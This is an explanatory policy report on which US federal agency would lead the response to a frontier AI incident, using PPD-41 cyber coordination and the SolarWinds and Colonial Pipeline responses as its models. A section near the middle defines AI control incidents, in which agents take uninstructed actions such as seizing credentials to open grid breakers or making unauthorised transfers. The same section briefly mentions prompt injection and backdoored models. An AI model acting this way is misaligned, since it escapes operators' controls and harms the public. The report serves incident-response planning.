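# Which Agency Would Lead the US Response to an AI Incident? The PPD-41 Cyber Model and Its Limits

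## What does it mean for one agency to lead a federal emergency response?

In the United States, local and state authorities handle most emergencies. The federal government supports them when an event exceeds their resources or falls within a federal responsibility, and that support seldom comes from a single agency. After a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested the air, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent incident managers and went door to door checking on families, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). When several agencies respond to one event, the lead federal agency's job is to keep them working to the same plan. The President may name the lead agency during the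 crisis, a law or presidential directive may assign the role beforehand, or the agencies may agree on a lead among themselves.

In Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the White House (2016) decided in advance which agencies would lead the federal response to a serious cyberattack. An emergency that begins with an advanced AI system raises the same question of who leads, and any answer has to start from the general rules on federal emergencies.

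### Coordinating, commanding and paying

A lead agency gets no new legal powers. Each department acts under statutes that Congress wrote for it. Robert Roller, then a planning chief at FEMA, explained in Domestic Preparedness in 2022 that these powers are usually narrow and keep one cabinet secretary from directing another's work. When the President picks a lead, the other agencies keep using their own powers but coordinate with the lead agency.

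FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) lists the lead agency's duties. The lead appoints a senior official, decides which agencies need to take part, sets objectives and priorities, and looks for gaps. It also works out the strategy with states and companies, makes sure reports are passed along, and acts as the government's main spokesperson. Its role is roughly that of a committee chair, because an agency that disagrees with the lead's priorities still answers to its own secretary. A serious dispute between departments therefore has to go to the President.

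Command is the power to direct responders at the scene, and FEMA recognises three grounds on which a federal agency can hold it. A statute may grant it, as with the Coast Guard and the EPA, which direct the work of stopping oil and chemical releases. The agency may have jurisdiction over the place, as the Forest Service does when a national forest burns. Or a local government may delegate it, as Colorado jurisdictions did with search and rescue during the 2013 floods. A company's data centre is not federal property, so an agency that wanted to direct responders inside one would need a statute that gave it that power or a delegation from a local government, which could delegate only the power it had.

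The rules for funding a response are separate from the rules for who leads it. If the President declares an emergency or a major disaster under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act, FEMA can assign tasks to other departments and pay for them from the Disaster Relief Fund. Without a declaration, agencies spend their own budgets or reimburse each other under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another. The agency in charge of a problem may therefore pay FEMA for help. In 2021, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services reimbursed FEMA for helping it find and run shelters for unaccompanied children at the southwest border.

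During an earlier rise in the number of children arriving, in 2014, different agencies performed these functions. President Obama and the Secretary of Homeland Security chose FEMA to coordinate the response, but Customs and Border Protection and HHS remained responsible for the children's immediate needs. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA, told senators that his agency could bring the others together and use agreements between agencies to move funds to one that had "capabilities, but not authorization or funding".

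### Where disaster law stops

A Stafford Act declaration puts FEMA in the lead and provides funding. Since 1988 the Act has defined a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An AI-driven attack that blew up a refinery could therefore qualify, but one that froze a payment system could not.

The Act's other category, "emergency", is much broader. It covers any occasion when the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. Under that definition, a President could declare an emergency over almost any grave AI incident.

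Past practice gives some reason to doubt it, at least for accidents. The Congressional Research Service records that George H. W. Bush refused Alaska's request after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Bill Clinton refused New York's after TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, and Joe Biden refused Ohio's after East Palestine. Covid-19, by contrast, led to a nationwide emergency declaration and then to major disaster declarations for all fifty states, the first ever approved for an infectious disease. There is therefore a precedent for a declaration after a deliberate epidemic, but not after a software failure.

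The closest precedent for a national software failure is the Y2K problem, when officials feared that programs storing years as two digits would all fail at once. In February 1998 President Clinton gave a new presidential council the job of coordinating preparations, and FEMA chaired its working group on emergency services. But officials knew the date of the expected failure in advance, which is unlikely with an AI incident.

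### The general rules on who leads

Outside the Stafford Act, the starting point is the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), in which President George W. Bush made the Secretary of Homeland Security the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management". The Secretary must coordinate federal resources in a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency if any one of four conditions holds:

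- another federal agency, acting under its own authority, has asked for the Secretary's help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal assistance;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the President has told the Secretary to take charge.

Almost any serious AI incident would involve more than one federal agency within hours, so the directive, read literally, already assigns the lead to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

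Bush's directive greatly limited the role, however. Every other agency keeps its legal powers. The Attorney General leads criminal investigations of terrorism, generally through the FBI. The Secretary of Defense keeps command of any troops who help civilian authorities, and the Secretary of State coordinates the international side. The President's assistants coordinate policy, but the directive gives them no authority to order agencies to act. The Secretary of Homeland Security also gets no power to assign tasks to other departments, as Roller pointed out in Domestic Preparedness. According to Roller, no Secretary took overall charge of a major incident outside the department's core work between 2009 and 2022.

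HSPD-5 also ordered a single national plan for emergencies of every kind. That plan is now the National Response Framework, whose most recent public edition dates from 2019. The framework is always in effect, even without a disaster declaration. It organises federal help into "emergency support functions", standing groups of agencies that each cover one kind of need. FEMA, for example, coordinates the group for information and planning. Under the framework, the President may designate a lead agency, or the agencies involved may agree to recognise one.

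FEMA's 2023 operational plan has five annexes with more detailed plans for particular hazards, covering food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. There is no annex for AI. The annexes on biological incidents and power outages would still be useful for dealing with the consequences of some AI incidents, whatever the cause.

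The government also divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors and gives each a sector risk management agency, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025) describes. The Department of Energy is responsible for energy and the EPA for water, SecurityWeek reported, and the Treasury is responsible for finance. The current basis for this arrangement is National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024. Under it, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates across the sectors through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). An agency's role depends on which sector is affected, whatever the cause. If an AI system blacked out a city, the Department of Energy would have a role because the victim is a power company, just as it would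 if a storm caused the blackout. A single AI failure that hit banks, hospitals and pipelines together would involve several sector agencies, none with an obvious claim to lead the others.

Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), which Obama signed in November 2016, deals most directly with the choice of a lead agency. Obama meant it for emergencies without a Stafford Act declaration, where agencies' roles can be unclear. It lets the President designate a lead agency or lets the agencies recognise one. It was also the first directive to set out a lead agency's duties, which FEMA later included in its operational plan. Roller traces PPD-44 to officials' conclusion, drawn from the years after 2001, that defaulting to Homeland Security had not worked well and that one accountable cabinet secretary should lead, from the department with the most legal authority over the type of incident.

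FEMA must be ready to help whichever agency leads, though it may reduce that help to protect the work that statutes require of it. It could have few staff to spare. At the start of the hurricane season in June 2025, 12 per cent of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to respond to new disasters, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by the Congressional Research Service.

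PPD-44 and HSPD-5 differ on how the lead is chosen. Obama left the older HSPD-5 unchanged, and it points to the Secretary of Homeland Security as soon as a second agency is substantially involved, while PPD-44 leaves the choice to the President or the agencies. The conflict hardly matters for a hurricane or an oil spill, where statutes and long practice settle who leads, but it matters for a new kind of incident. FEMA concedes that in novel, complex or large-scale incidents federal authorities "may be overlapping, complicated, and/or uncertain", and its remedy is for the President to designate a lead. If the President has not yet done so and the agencies disagree, only the HSPD-5 default is left. Many officials with duties under PPD-44 also could not read it at first, because the government gave the text to only a small group of agencies, even though it was unclassified. It became public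 only in 2022.

President Trump put nearly all of these rules under review in March 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the National Security Adviser 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to recommend changes to HSPD-5, PPD-44 and other response policies, and 180 days for critical infrastructure policies, including NSM-22. PPD-41 was not on the list. Trump also asked for a move away from the "all-hazards approach", which uses one set of arrangements for every type of emergency. That could matter for AI in particular, because a hazard without its own plan depends on those general arrangements.

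In June 2026, seven months after the later deadline, the Congressional Research Service still treated HSPD-5, the 2019 framework and PPD-44 as current, so they are probably still in force in December 2026. NSM-22 was in force when Trump ordered its review, but its status since then is less certain.

### Five kinds of AI incident

"Frontier" AI means the most capable systems at a given time. A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of these systems causes, enables or threatens serious harm, whether through attack, misuse, theft or malfunction. This definition covers events with little in common beyond the technology, so a response that suits one may be useless for another.

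| Kind of incident | What happens | The AI system's part |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by people using AI | Attackers use AI to find software flaws, write malicious code or run intrusions | Tool |
| Theft of model weights | Someone copies the numbers that make up a trained model and can then run it without the developer's safeguards | Target |
| AI-assisted biological attack | People use AI to help them obtain, make or spread a pathogen | Tool, with disease as the harm |
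| AI control incident | AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's limits | Source |
| Malfunction in finance or infrastructure | A system fails at the job it was given, and markets, power or transport suffer | Source, but within its limits |

The control incident is the only new category, and it now has an official definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures with which an operator defines the task or keeps humans in oversight. The document is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which are the government's standards institute, its signals intelligence agency and its civilian cyber agency. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term federal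 documents have used for AI since President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An agent here is an AI system that can act on its surroundings by itself in pursuit of a goal. The event counts whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed, so many control incidents will never need a federal response.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies give the examples of agents that move physical machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or make financial transactions.

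Control incidents are harder to tell apart from malfunctions. If an AI system that balances a power grid misreads demand and cuts off power to a city, using only the controls its operator gave it, that is a malfunction. It would be a control incident if the system caused the same blackout by obtaining credentials it was never meant to have and using them to open the breakers.

The word "uninstructed" also matters. The three agencies count an action as instructed if it came from the operator or from "any adversarial source". Their two examples of adversarial sources are prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent reads and obeys as a command, and a backdoored model, in which someone has deliberately built in a hidden behaviour. Both belong with attacks by people because a person is behind the act. If an agent empties a company's bank account, the bank sees the same transfers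 whether the agent acted unprompted or a criminal hijacked it. Responders may need days with the operator's logs to find out which happened, and they will have to start work before they know.

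## How does PPD-41 divide the lead in a cyber incident?

PPD-41 splits the federal response to a serious cyber incident into parallel tasks, called lines of effort, each with its own lead agency. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads intelligence work. No agency leads the whole response. President Obama set out this arrangement on 26 July 2016 in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) and a longer annex.

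### Why Obama issued the directive

By 2016 Obama's officials had dealt with increasingly serious cyber incidents at companies and on the government's own networks. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures led them to create a Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC) inside ODNI, according to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*. Homeland Security had a first draft of a national plan for cyber incidents in 2009 but finished it only after Obama's directive, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.

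Companies had a more basic complaint, that they did not know whom to contact. Lisa Monaco, Obama's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, said the directive would help answer a question she heard too often after an attack: "who do I call for help?" MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that a hearing earlier that month had shown the same confusion among small businesses.

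Obama ordered the Justice Department and Homeland Security to keep a public fact sheet of contacts up to date. He also required whichever agency first learned of an incident to alert the others quickly, so that a victim who called the wrong office would still reach the right one. He did not create a single number to call, and in 2024 the government's draft guidance still offered victims separate reporting channels at CISA, the FBI and the Secret Service.

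### What counts as a cyber incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that harms, or is about to harm, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computer systems, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An exploitable security flaw may also count, even if no one has exploited it yet.

The definition does not require an attacker, and the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature among the dangers to networked infrastructure. But the rest of the arrangement mostly assumes that a person or a foreign government is behind the event. Investigators are supposed to find whoever did it, and officials rank an incident's severity based on reported threats or observed malicious activity. That assumption fits poorly when the cause may be an AI system acting on its own.

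A cyber incident, or a group of related incidents, is *significant* if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security interests, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. "Public confidence" could cover almost any widely reported breach, so the threshold depends heavily on officials' judgement. An incident on a federal agency's network qualifies automatically if it meets the test for a "major incident" under federal information security law.

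The three lines of effort apply to every cyber incident, but the lead agency roles and most of the coordinating bodies apply only to significant ones.

The White House published a scale from 0 to 5 along with the directive to help agencies judge severity consistently. The descriptions below follow Matthews's November 2026 Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

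| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences likely |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives |

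An incident at level 3 or above is significant. The scale is qualitative, so someone has to judge each incident's level. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, a group of agencies that meets at the White House would choose the level by consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they disagreed. CISA also listed a national process for scoring incidents as unfinished work, eight years after the scale came out. Until that process exists, two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether an incident reaches level 3.

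### Who leads which part

Threat response mainly means investigating the incident. Investigators go to the victim's site, collect evidence, work out who was responsible, connect the incident to others and look for ways to disrupt the attacker. The Justice Department leads this work through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, which brings together investigators from many agencies. The reason given in the directive is that it will often be at least possible that a foreign government is involved in a significant incident. The FBI was already doing this work, and James Trainor, an assistant director of the bureau, said PPD-41 "codifies" its role.

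The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping the victim and protecting others who might be hit next. According to MeriTalk, Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, described it as helping the victim find the intruder, repair the system, patch the flaw and keep the incident from spreading. The department also assesses whether the damage could spread through an industry or a region. In 2016 it handled asset response through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, and it now does so through CISA.

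ODNI leads intelligence support, which is less visible to the victim. Its analysts build a shared picture of the threat, study trends and identify what the government does not yet know. They also support efforts to weaken an adversary's capabilities. Obama assigned this work to ODNI, acting through CTIIC, the centre his officials set up after the Sony attack.

A fourth line of effort applies when the victim is a federal agency. That agency leads the work of keeping services running, protecting personal data, notifying people as the law requires, and answering questions from the press and Congress.

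A private company does the equivalent work for itself, and the federal government usually stays out of it. Federal responders also generally leave it to the company to tell other firms and the public what happened. If they see a strong federal interest in making their own statement, they coordinate it with the company as far as possible. The White House acknowledged that, for the victim, this part of the response "may well be the most important". If the company runs critical infrastructure, the agency responsible for that sector coordinates federal efforts to understand the incident's effects on the company's business.

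The lead agencies have much the same duties. Each coordinates the other agencies working on its line of effort, coordinates that work with the other lines and with the victim, and asks the White House for more resources if needed.

Military and intelligence networks are exceptions. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the Secretary of Defense manages both threat response and asset response on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' networks. If an incident forces a civilian agency to shut down a system, that agency decides when to restart it. When the incident affects several agencies or services to the public, the White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response send the agency a joint written recommendation, but the agency still makes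 the decision.

The FBI and CISA share some tasks, such as talking to the victim and passing on what they learn, and their aims can conflict. Suppose the FBI wants to watch an intruder in a company's network for two more days to identify them, while CISA wants the company to lock the intruder out at once. PPD-41 requires responders to balance the investigation against the victim's need to resume normal operations, but it does not rank one lead above the other.

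### How the agencies coordinate

The arrangement has three levels. A disagreement like that would start at the lowest, in the field, where FBI and Homeland Security staff coordinate with each other and with the victim, sometimes from the victim's offices.

Above them is the Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary body for a single incident and the main way in which agencies coordinate their operations. Its core members are the three lead agencies. The agencies responsible for any affected sectors join them, and the group can bring in states, companies and foreign governments. It can form in three ways:

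- the White House's Cyber Response Group, or one of the two senior National Security Council committees above it, orders it;
- two or more of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group ask for it;
- a significant incident hits infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as so important that a cyber incident there could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

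In the third case, the UCG must form. In the others, someone has to decide that it is worth forming, so reaching level 3 does not by itself create one. The White House's 2016 fact sheet gave a different impression by describing level 3 as the trigger for the coordination arrangements. CISA's 2024 draft is closer to the directive's text because it treats a UCG as possible but not automatic at level 3.

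Once formed, the group sets priorities for response and recovery, shares information among its members and tries to keep public statements consistent. It dissolves when the response no longer needs more than one agency, or no longer needs the special procedures that agencies adopt for a major incident. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days. Every agency that regularly attends the Cyber Response Group had 90 days from July 2016 to write plans for expanding its operation in a crisis. The plans had to provide for a trained senior executive to oversee the agency's part in a UCG.

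The Cyber Response Group is the highest of the three levels. Unlike a UCG, it is a standing body and deals more with policy than operations. The annex made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", its chair. Its usual members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ODNI, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Secret Service. They receive regular updates on significant incidents, take up disputes that a UCG cannot settle and send recommendations to the National Security Council's committees when a decision needs more senior officials. The President chairs the council itself.

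### No overall lead and no new powers

Neither the directive nor its annex names a chair for the UCG. CISA's 2024 draft would let CISA act as the group's "executive secretariat", an administrative role. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. If the FBI and CISA cannot agree, they take the dispute to the White House.

Like any lead role, these roles give the three agencies no new legal powers. CISA, for example, gives private companies technical help when they ask for it, but the directive does not allow CISA to enter a company's network without permission.

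A good argument for dividing the lead is that Congress gave the powers to investigate crimes, assist victims and collect intelligence to different agencies, and a presidential directive cannot move them. CISA's draft makes a similar point, that no single agency can meet all the needs of a response. The disadvantage is that no official below the President is accountable for the overall result. In PPD-44, issued four months after PPD-41, Obama preferred a single lead agency for emergencies in general.

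The division becomes more complicated when a cyber incident has physical effects. If hackers blacked out a city, the FBI, CISA and ODNI would lead the cyber response, but others would be responsible for helping hospitals without power. CISA's draft plan covers only the cyber response and leaves the wider consequences to arrangements under HSPD-5. The annex to PPD-41 requires the two sides to form a combined coordination group but does not specify who would lead it.

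PPD-41 provided no money. Congress filled part of that gap in 2021 with the Cyber Response and Recovery Act. The Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, declare a significant incident if other available resources are likely to fall short. A declaration makes a dedicated fund available and puts CISA in charge of coordinating every federal agency's asset response to that incident. It expires after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. The Act strengthens CISA's role as one of the three leads but does not put it above the FBI or ODNI.

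### What has changed since 2016

Congress created CISA in November 2018 by turning a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security into an agency with its own statute. The department kept the lead for asset response, and CISA took over the work. CISA must also by law update, maintain and exercise the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP), the plan for putting PPD-41 into practice.

The National Cyber Director is a newer post, which Congress created within the White House in January 2021. The Director, who needs Senate confirmation, advises the President and coordinates cyber policy across the government (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The founding statute also requires the Director to coordinate the development of integrated plans for responding to major cyberattacks. But it does not change any agency head's operational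 authority, so the Director cannot order the FBI or CISA to act.

PPD-41 was issued before the post of National Cyber Director existed and gives the Director no role. In CISA's 2024 draft, the Director's one specific task during an incident is to advise on whether to declare a significant incident under the 2021 Act. The draft places leadership of the Cyber Response Group in the "Executive Office of the President" but does not specify whether the Director or another White House official would chair it.

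Sean Cairncross left the post in November 2026, and on 19 November President Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, according to the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Matishak described Davies as the acting director. But three days after Matishak's article, DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would run the office while Davies sought confirmation. If so, Clayton, who heads one of PPD-41's three lead agencies, is also, for now, the official whom Homeland Security must consult before it declares a significant incident.

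Clayton's agency, ODNI, has changed its cyber work since Obama assigned it the intelligence lead. In August 2025 his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut ODNI by nearly half. In a fact sheet, ODNI called CTIIC redundant because the National Intelligence Council already followed cyber threats, and promised to move the centre's core functions to that council and to ODNI's Mission Integration staff. ODNI estimated that this would save about $10 million a year, out of more than $700 million for the whole plan.

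Critics thought the centre was worth far more than that. It gave infrastructure companies monthly classified briefings and bought commercial threat data for all federal agencies under a single contract, according to *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Current and former officials also told Defense One (2025) that the centre was critical for sharing cyber information across the US government and with other governments. Lawmakers had few ways to stop Gabbard because Congress had funded the centre but never written it into law, despite a recommendation from its Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

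The centre has probably stopped working as a separate body, though it is hard to establish whether anything still operates under its name. An undated ODNI web page, *CTIIC*, describes it as the lead federal agency for intelligence support in significant cyber incidents, but the page may be out of date. ODNI keeps the lead whether or not the centre still exists, because Obama assigned the role to ODNI and named the centre only as the means of carrying it out. It is less clear which staff would now do the work in a crisis.

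### The unfinished update to the response plan

The annex to PPD-41 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a national response plan, and the department issued the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP) in 2016. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a new version. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) set the end of 2024 as the deadline for approving and publishing it.

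CISA had produced only a draft by then. It published the text, written in close coordination with the National Cyber Director's office, in December 2024, and public comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA does not appear to have issued a final version since, and Matthews was still describing the update as a draft in November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that CISA produced new guidance that month on major risks, national preparedness and its own ability to respond, but CISA wrote it for its own staff. The 2016 plan is therefore probably still the official one.

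The draft would keep the same three lead agencies. Its main additions are that agencies would begin using parts of the plan at level 2, before an incident counts as significant, and that it sets out who makes each important decision. For example, agencies would decide together when to end the response, while CISA would decide whether to convene companies to work on asset response.

CISA also attached a list of unfinished work, which included a "concept of operations" describing how the UCG would form, who would take part and how it would run. Obama had ordered Homeland Security and the Justice Department to submit one within 180 days, by January 2017. Either they never completed it or it needed replacing by 2024, so the main body for coordinating a response lacked an up-to-date concept of operations eight years after Obama created the group.

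PPD-41 and its annex, both from 2016, do not mention AI. Neither does CISA's 42-page draft, which came out two years after ChatGPT's public release and repeats the 2016 definitions almost word for word. An official who wanted to use the plan for an AI incident would first have to show that the event was a cyber incident.

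## How well has PPD-41 worked in practice?

Since 2020, four major incidents have tested PPD-41 or could have. In the three that involved attackers, the FBI and CISA mostly kept to the roles it assigns them. But PPD-41 puts no one in charge of the whole response, and in the two best-documented cases, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, the White House took on that role itself. Members of Congress objected after SolarWinds that nobody seemed to be leading the response, and after Colonial Pipeline that the wrong department was leading it.

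| Incident | Cause | UCG | Who coordinated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, from December 2020 | Russian espionage through a software update | Yes | A White House official, Anne Neuberger, from early 2021 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Criminal ransomware | None announced | A White House team, with the Energy Department as lead agency |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty software update, with no attacker | None announced | No named lead; the company handled the repair |
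| Salt Typhoon, from autumn 2024 | Chinese espionage in telephone networks | Yes | The UCG, which the White House convened |

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Jennifer Franks of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told Federal News Network that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019. The intruders hid a back door in an Orion update, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers. HSToday reported that the operation went unnoticed for more than a year, until a private security firm found it and told CISA.

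On 16 December 2020 the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced that they had formed a UCG under PPD-41. Marañon (2020) reprinted the announcement in *Joint Intelligence Community Statement on the SolarWinds Orion Cyber Incident*. It closely follows the directive's division of work. The FBI was investigating and contacting victims, CISA had ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off Orion, and ODNI was pulling together intelligence.

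By 5 January 2021 the NSA was supporting the group. About 18,000 customers had received the bad update, but the intruders had gone further into the systems of a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies, according to CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). In February officials said the intruders had compromised at least nine agencies and about 100 companies, according to Fox's *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (2021).

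On 9 February 2021, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the heads of ODNI, the NSA, the FBI and CISA to complain of a "disjointed and disorganized response" (Warner and Rubio, 2021). They asked the agencies to "name and empower a clear leader". They feared that important tasks would go undone because they were not central to any one agency's job.

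Warner and Rubio did not blame PPD-41 itself. They pointed out that it lets the agencies in a UCG agree to put their people and equipment under different control, and urged the agencies to reach such an agreement. There is no public sign that they did.

The White House replied within hours that the response already had a leader. National Security Council spokeswoman Emily Horne said that Neuberger, the new deputy national security adviser for cyber, had been running the process "since day one", according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). Horne also called the senators "mistaken", MeriTalk reported. The next day, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *SSCI Chair & Vice Chair Statement on Anne Neuberger* (2021), Warner and Rubio welcomed the choice of Neuberger but repeated that the response to date had lacked leadership.

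"Day one" must have meant 20 January, the first day of the Biden administration, five weeks after the UCG started work. Even if Neuberger did take charge that day, two of the best-briefed members of Congress did not know it three weeks later. The senators had asked the agencies to choose a leader from among themselves, but they got a White House official placed over all the agencies.

The White House judged the response a success. In April 2021 it closed the SolarWinds UCG and a second one, which had handled a hack of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. In the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), Neuberger credited the Exchange group with bringing in companies at both executive and working level, which sped up Microsoft's work on a one-click repair tool. In the SolarWinds case, the FBI and Justice Department had narrowed the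 possible victims outside government from 16,800 to fewer than 100, so responders could concentrate on the organisations the Russians had actually exploited.

GAO's review, published in January 2022, was also largely favourable. Franks told Federal News Network that the UCG had given agencies "one voice" to listen to, so they knew whose instructions took precedence. According to GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022), agencies found that a central forum improved coordination among themselves and with companies. But they found that sharing information was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had preserved too little data for investigators to use. Franks attributed part of the delay to classification, because intelligence agencies, law enforcement and companies could not all see the same material.

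GAO made no new recommendations. Its review described what had happened and collected lessons from the agencies involved. It is therefore good evidence that the agencies could work together, but it provides little evidence about whether a single lead agency would have done better.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general was more critical of CISA. DHS OIG's *CISA Made Progress* found that the agency lacked staff, secure space and backup communications. According to HSToday's account of the audit, this left CISA with no alternative system when its main network was compromised, and unable to coordinate its federal response effectively or make proper use of other agencies' intelligence. The department was itself one of the Russians' victims, and in fiscal year 2022 alone it spent $93 million on recovering from the breach and reducing its vulnerabilities.

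Most of these failures came from a lack of capacity. Making CISA the sole lead would not have fixed them, because an agency with too few staff to run one line of effort would have had more trouble running three.

### Colonial Pipeline

On Friday 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline reported that criminals had infected its business computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut its pipeline to stop the malware from reaching the systems that control fuel flow. The pipeline runs 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to Good Morning America. It stayed shut for about a week, and drivers struggled to find petrol.

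White House officials took charge that evening. Two of President Biden's advisers, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on homeland security and Brian Deese on the economy, put together a temporary team of cabinet-level officials and held calls several times a day, according to Axios' *Inside the White House response to Colonial hack* (2021). On Monday, at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Sherwood-Randall called the Energy Department "the lead agency for incident response in this case".

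PPD-41 gives the Energy Department no such role. Energy was also not the sector risk management agency for pipelines. Homeland Security, through the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), shared that job with the Department of Transportation. Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021) pointed out that TSA was not on Sherwood-Randall's list of the agencies involved.

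Eric Goldstein, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, defended the choice at a June hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline*, 2021). He separated the event into an intrusion, a national response and a fuel problem. The FBI and CISA handled the intrusion as PPD-41 prescribes. The Secretary of Homeland Security helped coordinate the national response with the White House. The Department of Energy was central, Goldstein said, because the country was worried about fuel and the department knew most about supplying it.

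That defence is reasonable, because Colonial had hired a private firm to deal with its computers and the most urgent federal job was keeping petrol stations supplied. By Monday, Department of Energy analysts were assessing supplies, and the Department of Transportation had relaxed limits on driving hours for fuel lorries in 17 states and the District of Columbia. Sherwood-Randall had also been deputy energy secretary under Obama and had dealt with issues involving the same pipeline, so the department may have been a natural choice for her.

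At the time, however, Sherwood-Randall described a less clear division of roles than Goldstein did. She described Energy as the lead for "incident response", not just for fuel, and said it had gathered oil, gas and electricity companies to discuss the ransomware and how to guard against it. Warning other possible victims was CISA's job, and CISA was preparing its own warning to infrastructure companies that same day.

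Colonial had not contacted CISA, which learned of the attack from the FBI. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators on 11 May that he did not think the company would have called if the FBI had not told CISA, CyberScoop reported. Four days after the attack, CISA still lacked the technical details it needed to help others detect and block the same ransomware, according to Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data on Colonial Hack* (2021).

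Part of PPD-41 did work here, since the FBI alerted CISA as the directive requires. The two agencies published a joint advisory within four days and added technical indicators later, and more than 8,000 people joined a CISA call about the attack. But a clearer lead agency would not have changed the fact that Colonial held the best evidence, that CISA had no power to demand it, and that the company declined CISA's technical help.

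The government also never classed the attack as a significant cyber incident. When Andrew Garbarino, the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee, asked why, Goldstein replied that the event as a whole was "unequivocally significant", but that the cyber part probably fell below the threshold because a trusted firm was managing it well and the ransomware was a familiar type.

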